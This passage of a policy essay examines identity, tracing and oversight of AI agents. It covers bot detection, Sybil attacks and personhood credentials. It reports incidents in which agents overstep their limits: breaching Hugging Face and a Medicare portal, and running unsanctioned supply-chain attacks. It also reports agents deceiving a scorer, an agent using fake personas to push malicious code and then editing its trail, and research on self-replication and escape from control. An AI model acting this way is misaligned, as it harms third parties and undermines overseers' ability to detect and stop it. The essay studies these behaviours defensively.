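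Limiting the Medicare agent's authority would have been harder. A sensible rule would have let it read only published statistics, but the portal would have had to enforce that rule, and the portal had the flaw. In Anthropic's and Google's tests, a fixed list of permitted targets, enforced outside the agent, could have kept the agents away from real companies, but only if someone had filled in the list correctly. Where the evaluations were misconfigured, the list might have been wrong too.

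Stored activity records proved more useful than any identifier would have been. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing records it had kept of old runs. The review has since grown to about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day, Information Age reports, with AI models helping to read it. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unintended activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). But few companies could afford a search on this scale, and reviewing records two months later is too late to stop an agent.

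### Alerts that people did not act on

These incidents can also be read as showing that developers mainly need to contain and monitor their own agents, and the events before the Hugging Face attack support that reading. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. Staff investigated further alerts on 27 June and 5 July and traced the first to the right test. They failed to understand what the activity meant, rather than where it came from, and testing continued or soon resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI failed to act on these warnings, and the advisory firm IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reads the company's own account as evidence of a poor response to them.

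OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI was testing the monitoring on a case it already understood, and these agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. Agents whose reasoning is harder to read might not trigger the same alert. The 30-minute rule may be the more important change, because it also covers alerts that staff do not understand, like the one on 27 June.

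Containment and internal monitoring mattered more for stopping the agents in these cases than anything Hugging Face or Services Australia could have asked an agent to present. The developers could end a run at any time, and doing so earlier would have spared the victims altogether. Better identifiers would mostly have helped the investigation afterwards.

But this advantage depends on the agent running on the machines of a developer that wants to stop it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, predicts an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not rule out that the attacker was using an open-weight model. If the attacker had been using one, there might have been no second company with transcripts to compare and no friendly request about stolen credentials. Hugging Face would still have had the storage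 account and any other clues the operator left, but it might have needed months and a court order to identify the operator, if it could at all. These incidents are therefore poor evidence that tracing will work against a hostile operator.

### Who has to tell the victim?

Even a developer that knows what its agent did may not disclose it promptly. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

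On 16 September, OpenAI introduced its own disclosure rules and described six more incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. Under the new rules, OpenAI has six business days to publish an incident that is ready for disclosure and twelve to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company now notifies affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

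Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. A short legal deadline could have removed most of the 29 days OpenAI waited after documenting the Medicare breach. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, when the incident was in OpenAI's records but the company had not found it. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident might also give it a reason not to look, unless the law requires it to search its records.

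A warning also needs to reach someone who can act on it. A designated government contact would have shortened the nine-day gap between OpenAI's email and the call to the Prime Minister's office. Victims do not always want publicity. The documents from November show that, on 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to disclose the breach without mutual agreement. A law that required OpenAI to tell only the agency could have left other organisations unaware that the same agents might have visited them.

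## What do bot detection and the fight against fake accounts teach?

The developers behind the incidents of 2026 cooperated with investigators, so we can learn little from those cases about operators who hide. Websites have dealt with hidden operators for more than twenty years, in the form of people who run spam bots and fake accounts. Some of the checks websites used stopped working as software improved, but others still work, for reasons that have little to do with how capable the software is.

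### Tests that people pass and software fails

A *CAPTCHA* is a short test that a website sets before it lets a visitor open an account, post a comment or buy a ticket. In a 2003 paper, the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed basing these tests on unsolved problems in AI, using tasks that people find easy and programs cannot do, such as reading warped letters. The test would keep bots out unless somebody wrote a program that could pass it, and writing that program would be progress in AI research.

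The second outcome, less welcome to websites, came within about a decade. By 2014, automated tools could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, as Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues recount in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023). Websites switched to other tasks, such as picking out the squares containing a bus or sliding a puzzle piece into place.

Websites also began to look at behaviour. With Google's reCAPTCHA, a visitor often only has to tick a box, while the service analyses her behaviour and shows her a picture test if it is unsure. Some sites display no test at all. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes how Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, combines browser fingerprints, checks inside the browser and machine learning into a score for how likely a request is to be automated. These signals still depend on software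 being bad at using a browser the way a person does.

Searles and colleagues measured how well the tests separated people from bots. They inspected 200 popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them, far more than any other type. They then had 1,000 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Half the participants knew that this was the task, and the other half met the CAPTCHAs while filling in forms to create accounts. A follow-up study of people who gave up brought the total to 1,400 participants and 14,000 CAPTCHAs. For bots, the researchers used the best results they could find in earlier papers:

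| Type of test | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, tick a box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, choose pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA, choose pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest, slide a piece | 28–30 | – | 5.3 | 96% |

The researchers conclude that bots can beat people on speed and accuracy. The comparison is rougher than it looks in the table, because the bot results come from separate experiments under different conditions. The human accuracy for ticking a box also matches the share of participants whom Google let through without showing them pictures, so it may not measure mistakes. For distorted text, the researchers counted how often participants agreed with each other, and average agreement rose from 65% to 85% when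 they ignored differences in capitalization. People are probably better at these tests than the table shows, but a test that bots pass at least 85% of the time does not keep them out, however well people do.

Searles and colleagues note that bot operators often send the tests to CAPTCHA farms, where people are paid to solve them. CAPTCHAs have therefore long worked partly by making each visit cost bot operators a little money. They also take up honest visitors' time and annoy them. In the follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, although they were being paid to finish. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using Google's tick-box CAPTCHA, concluded that websites should stop using the tick-box version and similar technology.

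General-purpose agents do not automatically have the skills of these specialised programs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on interactive puzzles that involve dragging, counting and clicking in the right order, and the best agents did far worse than people. As late as September 2026, Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* relayed an account in which one of Anthropic's most powerful models, trying to pick the odd shape out of a set, went over the same images so many times that the test expired.

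That is a single transcript, though, and CommentCaMarche's *Ces nouveaux CAPTCHA de Google sont conçus pour résister aux IA* reports that models based on ChatGPT have solved some CAPTCHAs, sometimes with convincing mouse movements. An agent can evidently be excellent at finding security holes but poor at an image puzzle. Website operators who rely on that weakness have no way to know when agents will overcome it.

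Since April 2026, Google has shown some suspicious visitors a QR code instead of a puzzle, according to CommentCaMarche. The visitor scans the code with a smartphone, and servers run by Google or Apple confirm that the phone is genuine. This check doesn't depend on the visitor's intelligence, so an agent gains no advantage from being better at puzzles. However, a fraudster can still buy phones or pay people to scan codes, and the method shuts out people who don't have a suitable phone.

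### Why strangers cannot prove that they are different

A website may care less about whether its visitors are human than about whether ten thousand of them are the same visitor. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that a large network without a trusted authority has no practical way to tell.

His model favors the defenders in that every message arrives and everyone can use cryptography, though participants know each other only through messages. Each honest participant presents one identity, while dishonest ones present as many as they can. Digital signatures don't solve the problem because anyone can create a million keys. A signature can show that a key's holder has returned, but not whether two keys belong to different parties.

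With no authority to ask, participants can check a newcomer themselves or accept the word of others. To check directly that two identities belong to different parties, they have to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. Douceur proves that an attacker can exploit each approach:

- **Unequal resources**: if an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant, it can present ρ identities. A puzzle that an old phone can solve in a minute lets a computer 5,000 times as powerful pass as 5,000 phones.
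- **Checks at different times**: an attacker can pass one check, free up its resources and pass the next. Even the old phone could then acquire 1,440 identities in a day.
- **Vouching**: suppose a newcomer gets in if *q* accepted identities vouch for it. An attacker that obtains *q* identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.
- **Uncoordinated vouching**: an attacker can show a different identity to each group of *q* honest participants at a different time. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, even the weakest attacker gets 100 identities.

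Preventing all this would require participants to have nearly identical resources, everyone to check every identity at the same time, and more participants to vouch for each newcomer than there are faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. They would be especially hard to meet in an open network of AI agents, because some agents run on a laptop and others in a data centre, and new ones start all the time.

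Designs for agent identity that avoid central control therefore tend to reintroduce an authority somewhere. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes "trustless" authentication, in which agents manage their own identifiers on a blockchain and authenticate each other without a central service. But its security analysis assumes that whoever issues an agent's credentials does so correctly. Transaction fees are less than one US dollar per identifier, so that issuer is the main obstacle to one party registering thousands of agents.

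A registry like the one Hadfield and colleagues describe could be the authority that Douceur's result requires, as long as it counts principals, the people or organizations that agents work for, rather than agents. A thousand copies of an agent may all work for one person, but they are separate running programs, and with enough rented computers, each could pass its own test at the same moment. That person could also register once with each of 30 registries if the registries never compared records.

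Douceur warns that a system can rely on an outside authority without acknowledging it. One storage system identified its members partly by their internet addresses, so its protection against fake members depended on the organisation that allocates addresses. A privacy feature proposed for unrelated reasons would have weakened that protection. A bank that treats every phone number or email account as a different customer takes the same risk, because the company that issues them could make them easier to get.

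### Three ways to make identities scarce

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into eleven approaches. About half of the papers either recommended certification by a trusted party, as Douceur had, or described the problem without offering a solution. Of the other approaches, charging for identities and using social connections are the most relevant to agents.

A *trusted issuer* checks applicants and gives each one a single credential. This can limit everyone to one identity, whatever their resources, but only if the issuer notices when someone applies twice.

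A *cost per identity* is something required for each new identity, such as a fee, a deposit, a phone number or some computing work. A person can still have two identities, but meeting the same requirement thousands of times becomes impractical. Computing work is a weak requirement for agents, because their operators already have access to powerful computers.

*Limits drawn from social connections* rely on the fact that fake accounts can befriend each other freely but need a real person's consent to connect with that person. Suppose 10,000 fake accounts have only 50 connections to real people. A platform that counts at most three votes per connection to a real person would count at most 150 of their votes. The method depends on people being choosy about whom they accept. An agent that can keep up a friendly conversation for weeks will be accepted more often than a silent account with a stolen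 photograph, so this defence may weaken as agents improve.

Some designs combine vouching with payments. In Larsen and Moghaddam's *NostrAgent* (2026), anyone can create an agent identity without a registry's approval, and agents vouch for each other's abilities. The system uses payments to set a minimum cost for each identity, so that building a false reputation becomes expensive. The prototype runs its checks quickly, but whether the cost deters anyone depends on how much a false reputation is worth.

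### What 10,000 fake identities cost

Suppose a shop gives every new account a $2 welcome credit, and a fraudster can turn the credit into cash. With 10,000 accounts, he collects $20,000. If each identity costs him 10 cents, he spends $1,000 and keeps $19,000. If each costs $20, he spends $200,000 and loses $180,000. The higher price makes the fraud unprofitable however skilled the fraudster is, and the shop doesn't have to detect any fake accounts.

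This leaves out the work of running the accounts. In general, the profit is

N × (g − c − r)

where N is the number of accounts, g the gain from each, c the price of an identity and r the cost of running the account. If a person needs 20 minutes per account and earns $6 an hour, r is $2 and the whole gain goes on wages. Agents can be copied as often as the fraudster likes, and each copy might do the same work for 5 cents. With these invented figures, the fraudster's profit or loss on 10,000 accounts would be:

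| Situation | Identities at 10 cents | Identities at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| People run the accounts, gain of $2 each | −$1,000 | −$200,000 |
| Agents run the accounts, gain of $2 each | +$18,500 | −$180,500 |
| Agents run the accounts, gain of $30 each | +$298,500 | +$99,500 |
| Agents run the accounts, gain of $2 each, with 1,000 accounts sharing one identity | +$19,499 | +$19,300 |

Cheap labour makes the fraud profitable when each identity costs 10 cents, but not when it costs $20. A high enough price can therefore still deter fraud after a large fall in the cost of running accounts. It may not if each account earns more. The gain could reach $30 if the fraudster used every identity at fifteen shops, or if the agents could sustain a longer scam. For a bank fraud that brings in $5,000 per identity, a $20 fee would hardly matter.

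The last line of the table is the most specific to agents. If the shop checks only that an agent has a valid credential, someone can use ten credentials for 10,000 accounts, so the price of a credential no longer matters. The shop has to limit what each identity can get, for example to one welcome credit, no matter how many agents present that identity.

Charging for every agent instance would also prevent this sharing, but it would penalize honest users. At $20 per agent, a company that ran 10,000 agents during a busy week would pay $200,000. It makes more sense to charge each principal once and limit what all of its agents do together. Even then, $20 is a lot of money to many people and trivial to a company. A deposit that honest users get back would be fairer, although they would still need the money up front.

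### Asking bots to identify themselves

Blocking all automated visitors has become impractical because they are so numerous and many are welcome. Fortune (2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 by Cloudflare's count, while the technology group Thales puts them at 53% of traffic. Neither company sees the whole web, and they disagree on the year in which bots overtook people. An online shop that blocked every bot would lose search engines and, increasingly, customers' shopping agents.

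The oldest way to set rules for bots on a website is *robots.txt*, a text file that lists which parts of the site a named bot may visit. It dates from 1994 and became a formal standard in 2022. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, explains its limits. The file can only allow or disallow, so a site cannot permit its pages to appear in search results while refusing their use for training AI. The site also cannot verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler of that name. Nothing forces bots to obey the file. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared bots to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared bot.

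*Web Bot Auth* replaces the bot's unsupported claim about its name with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the protocol, which works roughly like this:

1. The company behind a bot publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The bot signs each request and includes that address.
3. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature and remembers the keys for next time.
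4. The website decides whether to admit, slow down or block bots from that address.

The bot and the website need no prior contact, which suits agents that visit thousands of sites. The company can also replace its keys without losing its reputation, because websites identify it by its address rather than its key.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It does not show who runs the bot, whether the bot is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A basic signature works for any page on the same site until it expires, so someone who intercepts it can reuse it there. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and lets bots tie a signature to one page. A bot with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since the protocol "targets honest clients that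 want to be recognised". In Douceur's terms, the protocol lets a website recognise a returning visitor without limiting how many identities that visitor has.

Adoption of request signing grew quickly in 2026 from a very low base. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six products imitated ordinary Chrome browsers and connected through household or local internet addresses. Developers said that the crawlers of six products respected robots.txt, but they made no clear statement about how 16 products behaved on the web.

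Since then, Shopify (in May) and Google (in June) have started signing, and Amazon has added support to its browser for agents, according to the security vendor CHEQ. But *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*, from another vendor, NameOcean, says Google signs only part of its bot traffic. An IETF working group adopted the protocol as a draft on 1 September, so it is not yet a finished standard.

Checking signatures has progressed further than getting agents to sign. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as verifying signatures for websites. Cloudflare alone handles more than 20% of the web, as Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, so a few companies can make checking available to many sites. But Lumar describes the protocol as still niche on the open web. Weiss and colleagues give figures for total bot traffic but not for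 the share that is signed.

Agents will sign their requests if it gets them better treatment. CHEQ reports that Shopify's signed bots can make more requests than unsigned ones and take actions that unsigned ones can't. *The age of agents* describes Cloudflare's "signed agents" programme, which recognises agents that act for individual users, provided that they follow its policy. But being recognisable can also be a disadvantage. According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare planned to block bots in its "Agent" category from pages with advertising on new websites from 15 September 2026, unless the owner chose otherwise. An agent that passed as a person using Chrome would avoid that block.

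Chowdhury proposes adding more information to the signature, including the bot's stated purpose and a token that can show the site that the bot is acting for a subscriber without revealing who the subscriber is. In his prototype, the checks add less than a millisecond to each request. He acknowledges that a signed purpose can still be false, but the signature makes the lie traceable to the company that told it. That company can then lose its access, unless it sets up a new address.

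### A CAPTCHA for language models

A signature also does not show that the signer is an AI agent, because a simple spam script can hold a key and sign its requests. Xu and Li therefore propose a reverse CAPTCHA, a test that language models pass and simple scripts fail. The test-taker reads a long passage about invented people and things, then answers a question by working out the relevant facts. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the challenges correctly, using 1,647 tokens on average.

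They also looked at behaviour, recording 720 visits to shopping sites by twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Software trained on 40 features of these visits sorted them with 95.8% accuracy on average. Nine kinds of program is a small sample, though, and there was no incentive to disguise one as another.

The reversed test has a loophole because Xu and Li count a language model as participating if its output helps produce a response. A spam script can forward the question to a model, return the answer and then go on spamming without further help. If a million tokens cost $1, passing 10,000 tests would cost about $16, or 0.16 cents per identity. That is far below the 10 cents that failed to deter the fraudster in the shop. The test might still filter out the crudest scripts, whose operators will not bother to connect a model.

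### Certifying people instead of agents

Signed requests let a website recognise the bots that choose to sign. Bots that don't sign can mix with human visitors, who don't sign either. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that would let someone show a website that she is a real person without revealing which one.

The proposal has two basic requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody, including the issuer, should be able to connect a person's activity on different websites. One way to do this would be:

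1. A woman visits an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a real person who has not already enrolled.
2. Her phone creates a secret key, and the issuer adds the matching public key to its list.
3. On a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds the key to some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
4. The website receives a pseudonym that is always the same for her on that site but different everywhere else.

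If the site bans a user, she cannot return under a new name with a credential from the same issuer. The paper's argument depends on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. Neither limit has much to do with how well an agent can read distorted letters or imitate human mouse movements.

The credentials could also work for agents. If a woman let her agent present hers, a website would know that one person was behind it and could limit her agents to one person's share of tickets or votes, without learning who she was. But if her agent defrauded another customer, the site could ban her pseudonym, and neither it nor an investigator could trace the pseudonym to her. A registry that keeps the principal's name in escrow would allow tracing, but the credential would then no longer be untraceable, so services would need to choose between the two according to the stakes.

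Adler and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal. People without documents, a suitable phone or a nearby office could lose access to services that demand the credential. People might speak less freely if they did not believe the promise of anonymity. Issuers would become powerful, since refusing or cancelling a credential could exclude someone from much of the internet. Allowing several issuers would spread that power, but it would also let one person collect several credentials.

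Lending is a harder problem when the aim is to tell people from software. A credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that she is the one using it. If 10,000 people rented out their credentials for $50 each, a fraudster could pass as 10,000 real people for $500,000. That is far more than $1,000, so the credentials would still stop the welcome-credit fraud and much else, but they would not stop a campaign worth millions to whoever ran it. Requiring people to renew credentials in person would make long-term rental harder, but everyone would have to visit the office more often.

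Sites can begin using the idea without a national scheme. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* points out that many sites already know the person behind a request from her login or purchase history, and it describes tokens that such sites can issue. Such a token is only as reliable as the account behind it, which may be one of the cheap fakes that the token is supposed to help detect.

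### Which checks wear out

CAPTCHAs, behavioural scores and Xu and Li's reading test all rely on a gap in skill. They can work for years, but they fail when the gap closes, and more capable agents will close it by definition. Chan and colleagues suggested separate website entrances for agents, which also depend partly on such a gap. Websites will therefore eventually need to attract agents with something else, like Shopify's higher limits.

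Credentials rely on an issuer refusing to give anyone a second identity, and fees rely on each identity costing money. An agent cannot get another government credential by reasoning better, provided the issuing office does its job. These checks should therefore carry over to more capable agents much better than tests of skill, though an agent could still borrow a credential from a willing person or pay a fee from its earnings.

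Credentials can also depend indirectly on a skill gap between people and software. An issuer that enrols people over a video call assumes that software cannot produce a convincing live face. If software becomes able to do that, fraudsters can obtain as many genuine credentials as they want, all with valid signatures. Enrolling people in person avoids this assumption, but it is slow and expensive, and a corrupt clerk can still sell credentials.

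## Can more capable agents get past identity checks?

An agent capable enough to be dangerous may also be capable enough to get past identity checks. A careful issuer will not give it more credentials than a simpler agent, but it may be able to obtain a credential from a careless issuer, borrow one from a person, or work where nobody asks for one. Only one of these routes has to succeed. Identity checks would then stop mainly weak agents, which could do little harm anyway. They might even help strong agents, because a company that has seen a valid credential has less reason to investigate further.

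### What the tests have measured

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *RepliBench*, which separately tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet and stay out of human control. These skills include renting computers, getting money and keeping copies running. One task was to pass a simple *know-your-customer* check, in which a business verifies a new customer's identity before serving them. The tests used simulated services instead of real ones where possible.

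In AISI's tests, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups when given the hardest versions. The models handled cryptocurrency transactions well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed the identity check completely. AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system without "human enablers". It also expected performance on the identity check to improve substantially, because image generators had got better since the tests. Some failures may not reflect inability, because models sometimes ignored parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. A model with different training might therefore have scored higher.

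AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found rapid improvement on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete a sequence of steps undetected. The 60% is a combined figure, so the rate for identity checks alone could be quite different.

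In those tests, the researchers had asked the models to do these things, but agents have also done such things unasked. In July 2026, AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models and gave the agents real internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the runs, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used several false identities it had created to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through "human vigilance" rather than a reliable technical barrier.

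Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is not a reliable general rate, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, and faulty instructions led some agents to believe wrongly that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

Two later AISI tests, again with safeguards off, allow a comparison between generations of OpenAI's models. The first counted *supply-chain attacks* on targets outside the exercise. In these attacks, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates. The second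 test gave models no login credentials and asked them to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* report the results.

| Model | Runs with a complete attack outside the exercise | Network takeovers | Median time and cost per takeover |
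|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

A dash means these accounts don't give the result. GPT-6 Astra was more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol and also overstepped its task more often. The models may have behaved differently in the first test because they noticed signs of a simulation. In the second, a setup error gave them more access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warning against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. Neither test included a know-your-customer check, so they are only indirect evidence of how these models would do against one at a bank.

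### No credential, or a false one

When a service refuses an agent that has no credential, the check has worked, but the agent may still get around it. Coverage fails if the agent finds another service that doesn't require a credential, and binding fails if it gets one under a false name, because that credential doesn't lead to whoever is responsible.

AISI's agent took the second course when it invented people to support its proposal. GitHub, which hosted the software project, does not guarantee that each account belongs to a different person, so it relied on responding to misuse after it happened. When AISI reported the activity, GitHub confirmed that some of it had broken its terms of service, helped remove what the agent had left behind and notified the users the agent had contacted.

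Stricter checks on new accounts would make false identities harder to create, but would also burden every volunteer who wants to fix a bug. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for more consequential actions, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. That is sensible, but the agent's false identities only took part in a discussion, and posting a comment on a software project would probably count as low-risk.

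### A valid credential that the agent misuses

An agent may use a genuine credential, issued to the right principal, for something the principal never wanted. Coverage and binding both hold in that case, so oversight depends on response.

AISI had granted the agents the internet access they misused. Their unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later, on 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic, and staff terminated all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed for these tests as they ran.

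Better identity checks could not have shortened those three days, because AISI already knew whose agents they were. Narrower access would have left the agents with less to misuse. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it made these changes and was ready to resume most testing about two months after the incident.

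### A credential that someone else lends

Suppose an agent pays a man who knows it only online a small sum to open a cloud account for it in his own name. His documents and face are genuine, so the provider has no obvious reason to refuse him. Binding fails here even though the issuer made no mistake. It also fails when an agent uses someone's identity without their knowledge, as with the Hugging Face users whose credentials OpenAI's agents found.

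Agents can also share accounts with each other. In the AISI incident, one agent left accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents, running separately, found and used them. To the services involved, this could have looked like one person returning.

How far an investigator can trace an agent depends on whose account or credential it used. Someone who lent the agent his cloud account can say who contacted him and how he was paid. The owner of a stolen credential probably knows nothing about the thief, but she can cancel the credential. An account that another agent opened under an invented name and left for this one does not lead to any person.

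RepliBench's "human enablers" lend their credentials in this way, so an agent's ability to pass identity checks depends partly on how well it can recruit people. In its research on political persuasion, AISI found that larger models changed people's views more, and that specific training could make small models about as persuasive as larger ones. Changing someone's mind about a policy is different from getting her to hand over a bank login, but the research gives little reason to expect that people's reluctance to lend credentials will remain an effective defence as agents improve.

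### An agent with no principal

An agent could keep running after its operator abandons it, or after it copies itself to machines that nobody meant it to use. Binding then fails because there is no responsible person whom a credential could honestly name. Response also becomes harder because no provider or owner can switch the agent off.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report experiments at Anthropic and estimate that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as off-brand television boxes. Such a system would have no central point to shut off. It might double only every few days, but if it doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, it would grow from one device to about 1,000 within a month.

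In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could already complete the whole process, while smaller models made mistakes when they had to combine the steps. The tests were simplified, with some security steps removed (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*). Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, has also shown agents copying themselves between machines (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*), but those machines were intentionally vulnerable (Euronews, 2026). AISI's trends report found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

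An identity check can matter when an agent tries to get something from a business, such as a bank account or a faster computer. If the business requires a principal, the agent has to invent one, recruit one or go without. The check cannot stop an agent from running on someone's TV box.

Some legal proposals would make it harder to tell when no human is responsible for an agent. Hadfield and colleagues discuss companies that humans would create and own but only agents would run. Argentina's Congress is considering a version proposed by President Javier Milei, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. Such a company could be sued and would appear in a registry as a proper principal, but its owners might know nothing about what its agents were doing. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that if agents had legal personhood, people could use it to shift their own liability onto the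 agents.

### Why an imperfect check can still help

Even if a capable agent sometimes gets past a check, the check may still make an attack require more resources, slow it down, leave traces or force the agent to involve people. The software project's rule that a maintainer must approve changes is not an identity check, but it had several of these effects. To get its code approved, AISI's agent had to approach a stranger and argue in public through fake personas. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A member of the public became suspicious anyway and opened the code in a secure, isolated environment.

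Weak checks also become stronger in sequence. If an agent passes each check with probability p and its plan requires it to pass k of them, its chance of completing the plan is

pᵏ

An agent that passes each identity check 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing five in a row. This is one reason high scores on separate tasks do not show that an agent could replicate in the real world. But an agent that passes each check 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five, so a series of checks quickly becomes less protective as agents improve.

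The calculation treats the checks as independent. If all five businesses accept the same false document, an agent that gets past one check may get past them all. Checks that rely on different evidence, such as a document at one business and a payment history at another, give more protection than the same check repeated five times.

### Many agents, working fast

If 30 copies of the agent make the attempt instead of one, the chance that at least one succeeds is

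1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ

where n is the number of copies. With a 60% chance at each of five checks, that comes to about 91%. A series of checks that looks strong against one agent can be nearly useless against a crowd of them.

But the crowd also fails far more often. On average, about 28 of the 30 copies get caught at some check. If each failure has a 10% chance of prompting somebody to investigate and shut down the whole group, the chance that somebody does so is about 95%. Which number matters more depends on whether anyone can connect the copies, and whether they do so before one of them finishes. A business that rejects an application and tells nobody still faces many agents but gains nothing from their mistakes. Services therefore have a practical reason to share reports of failed attempts, despite the loss of privacy. Common identifiers or a marker search could also help here, even if some agents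 lie about who they are.

Copies may also learn from each other, as AISI's agents did when they reused old accounts. Once one copy finds a weak issuer, the other 29 can go straight to it, so the odds above, which assume independent attempts, no longer apply.

An agent's speed mostly affects whether defenders can respond in time. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network in about a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra needed. AISI took three days to discover its own incident, which would have been long enough for GPT-6 Astra to take over the simulated network, and for GPT-6.2 Astra to do it four times. The incident and the simulation are too different for a precise comparison, but a security team that takes days to notice an intrusion will clearly be too late.

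A mandatory waiting period can slow a fast agent. If a new account cannot send large payments for 24 hours, an agent cannot shorten the wait by thinking faster. But it can open 1,000 accounts at once and wait the same 24 hours for all of them, so the delay is useful only if the company uses that time to look for accounts run by the same agent.

Forcing agents to involve people has a similar weakness. An attack that approaches one maintainer fails if he refuses, but if copies of the agent approach 1,000 maintainers and 99% refuse, ten still accept. The 990 refusals could provide early warning, but only if the people who refused report what happened, and a busy volunteer may just close the message.

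### Checks that need the agent to cooperate

Some identity checks work only if the agent complies with them. This is easy to miss because checks that work on an unwilling agent can use the same credential.

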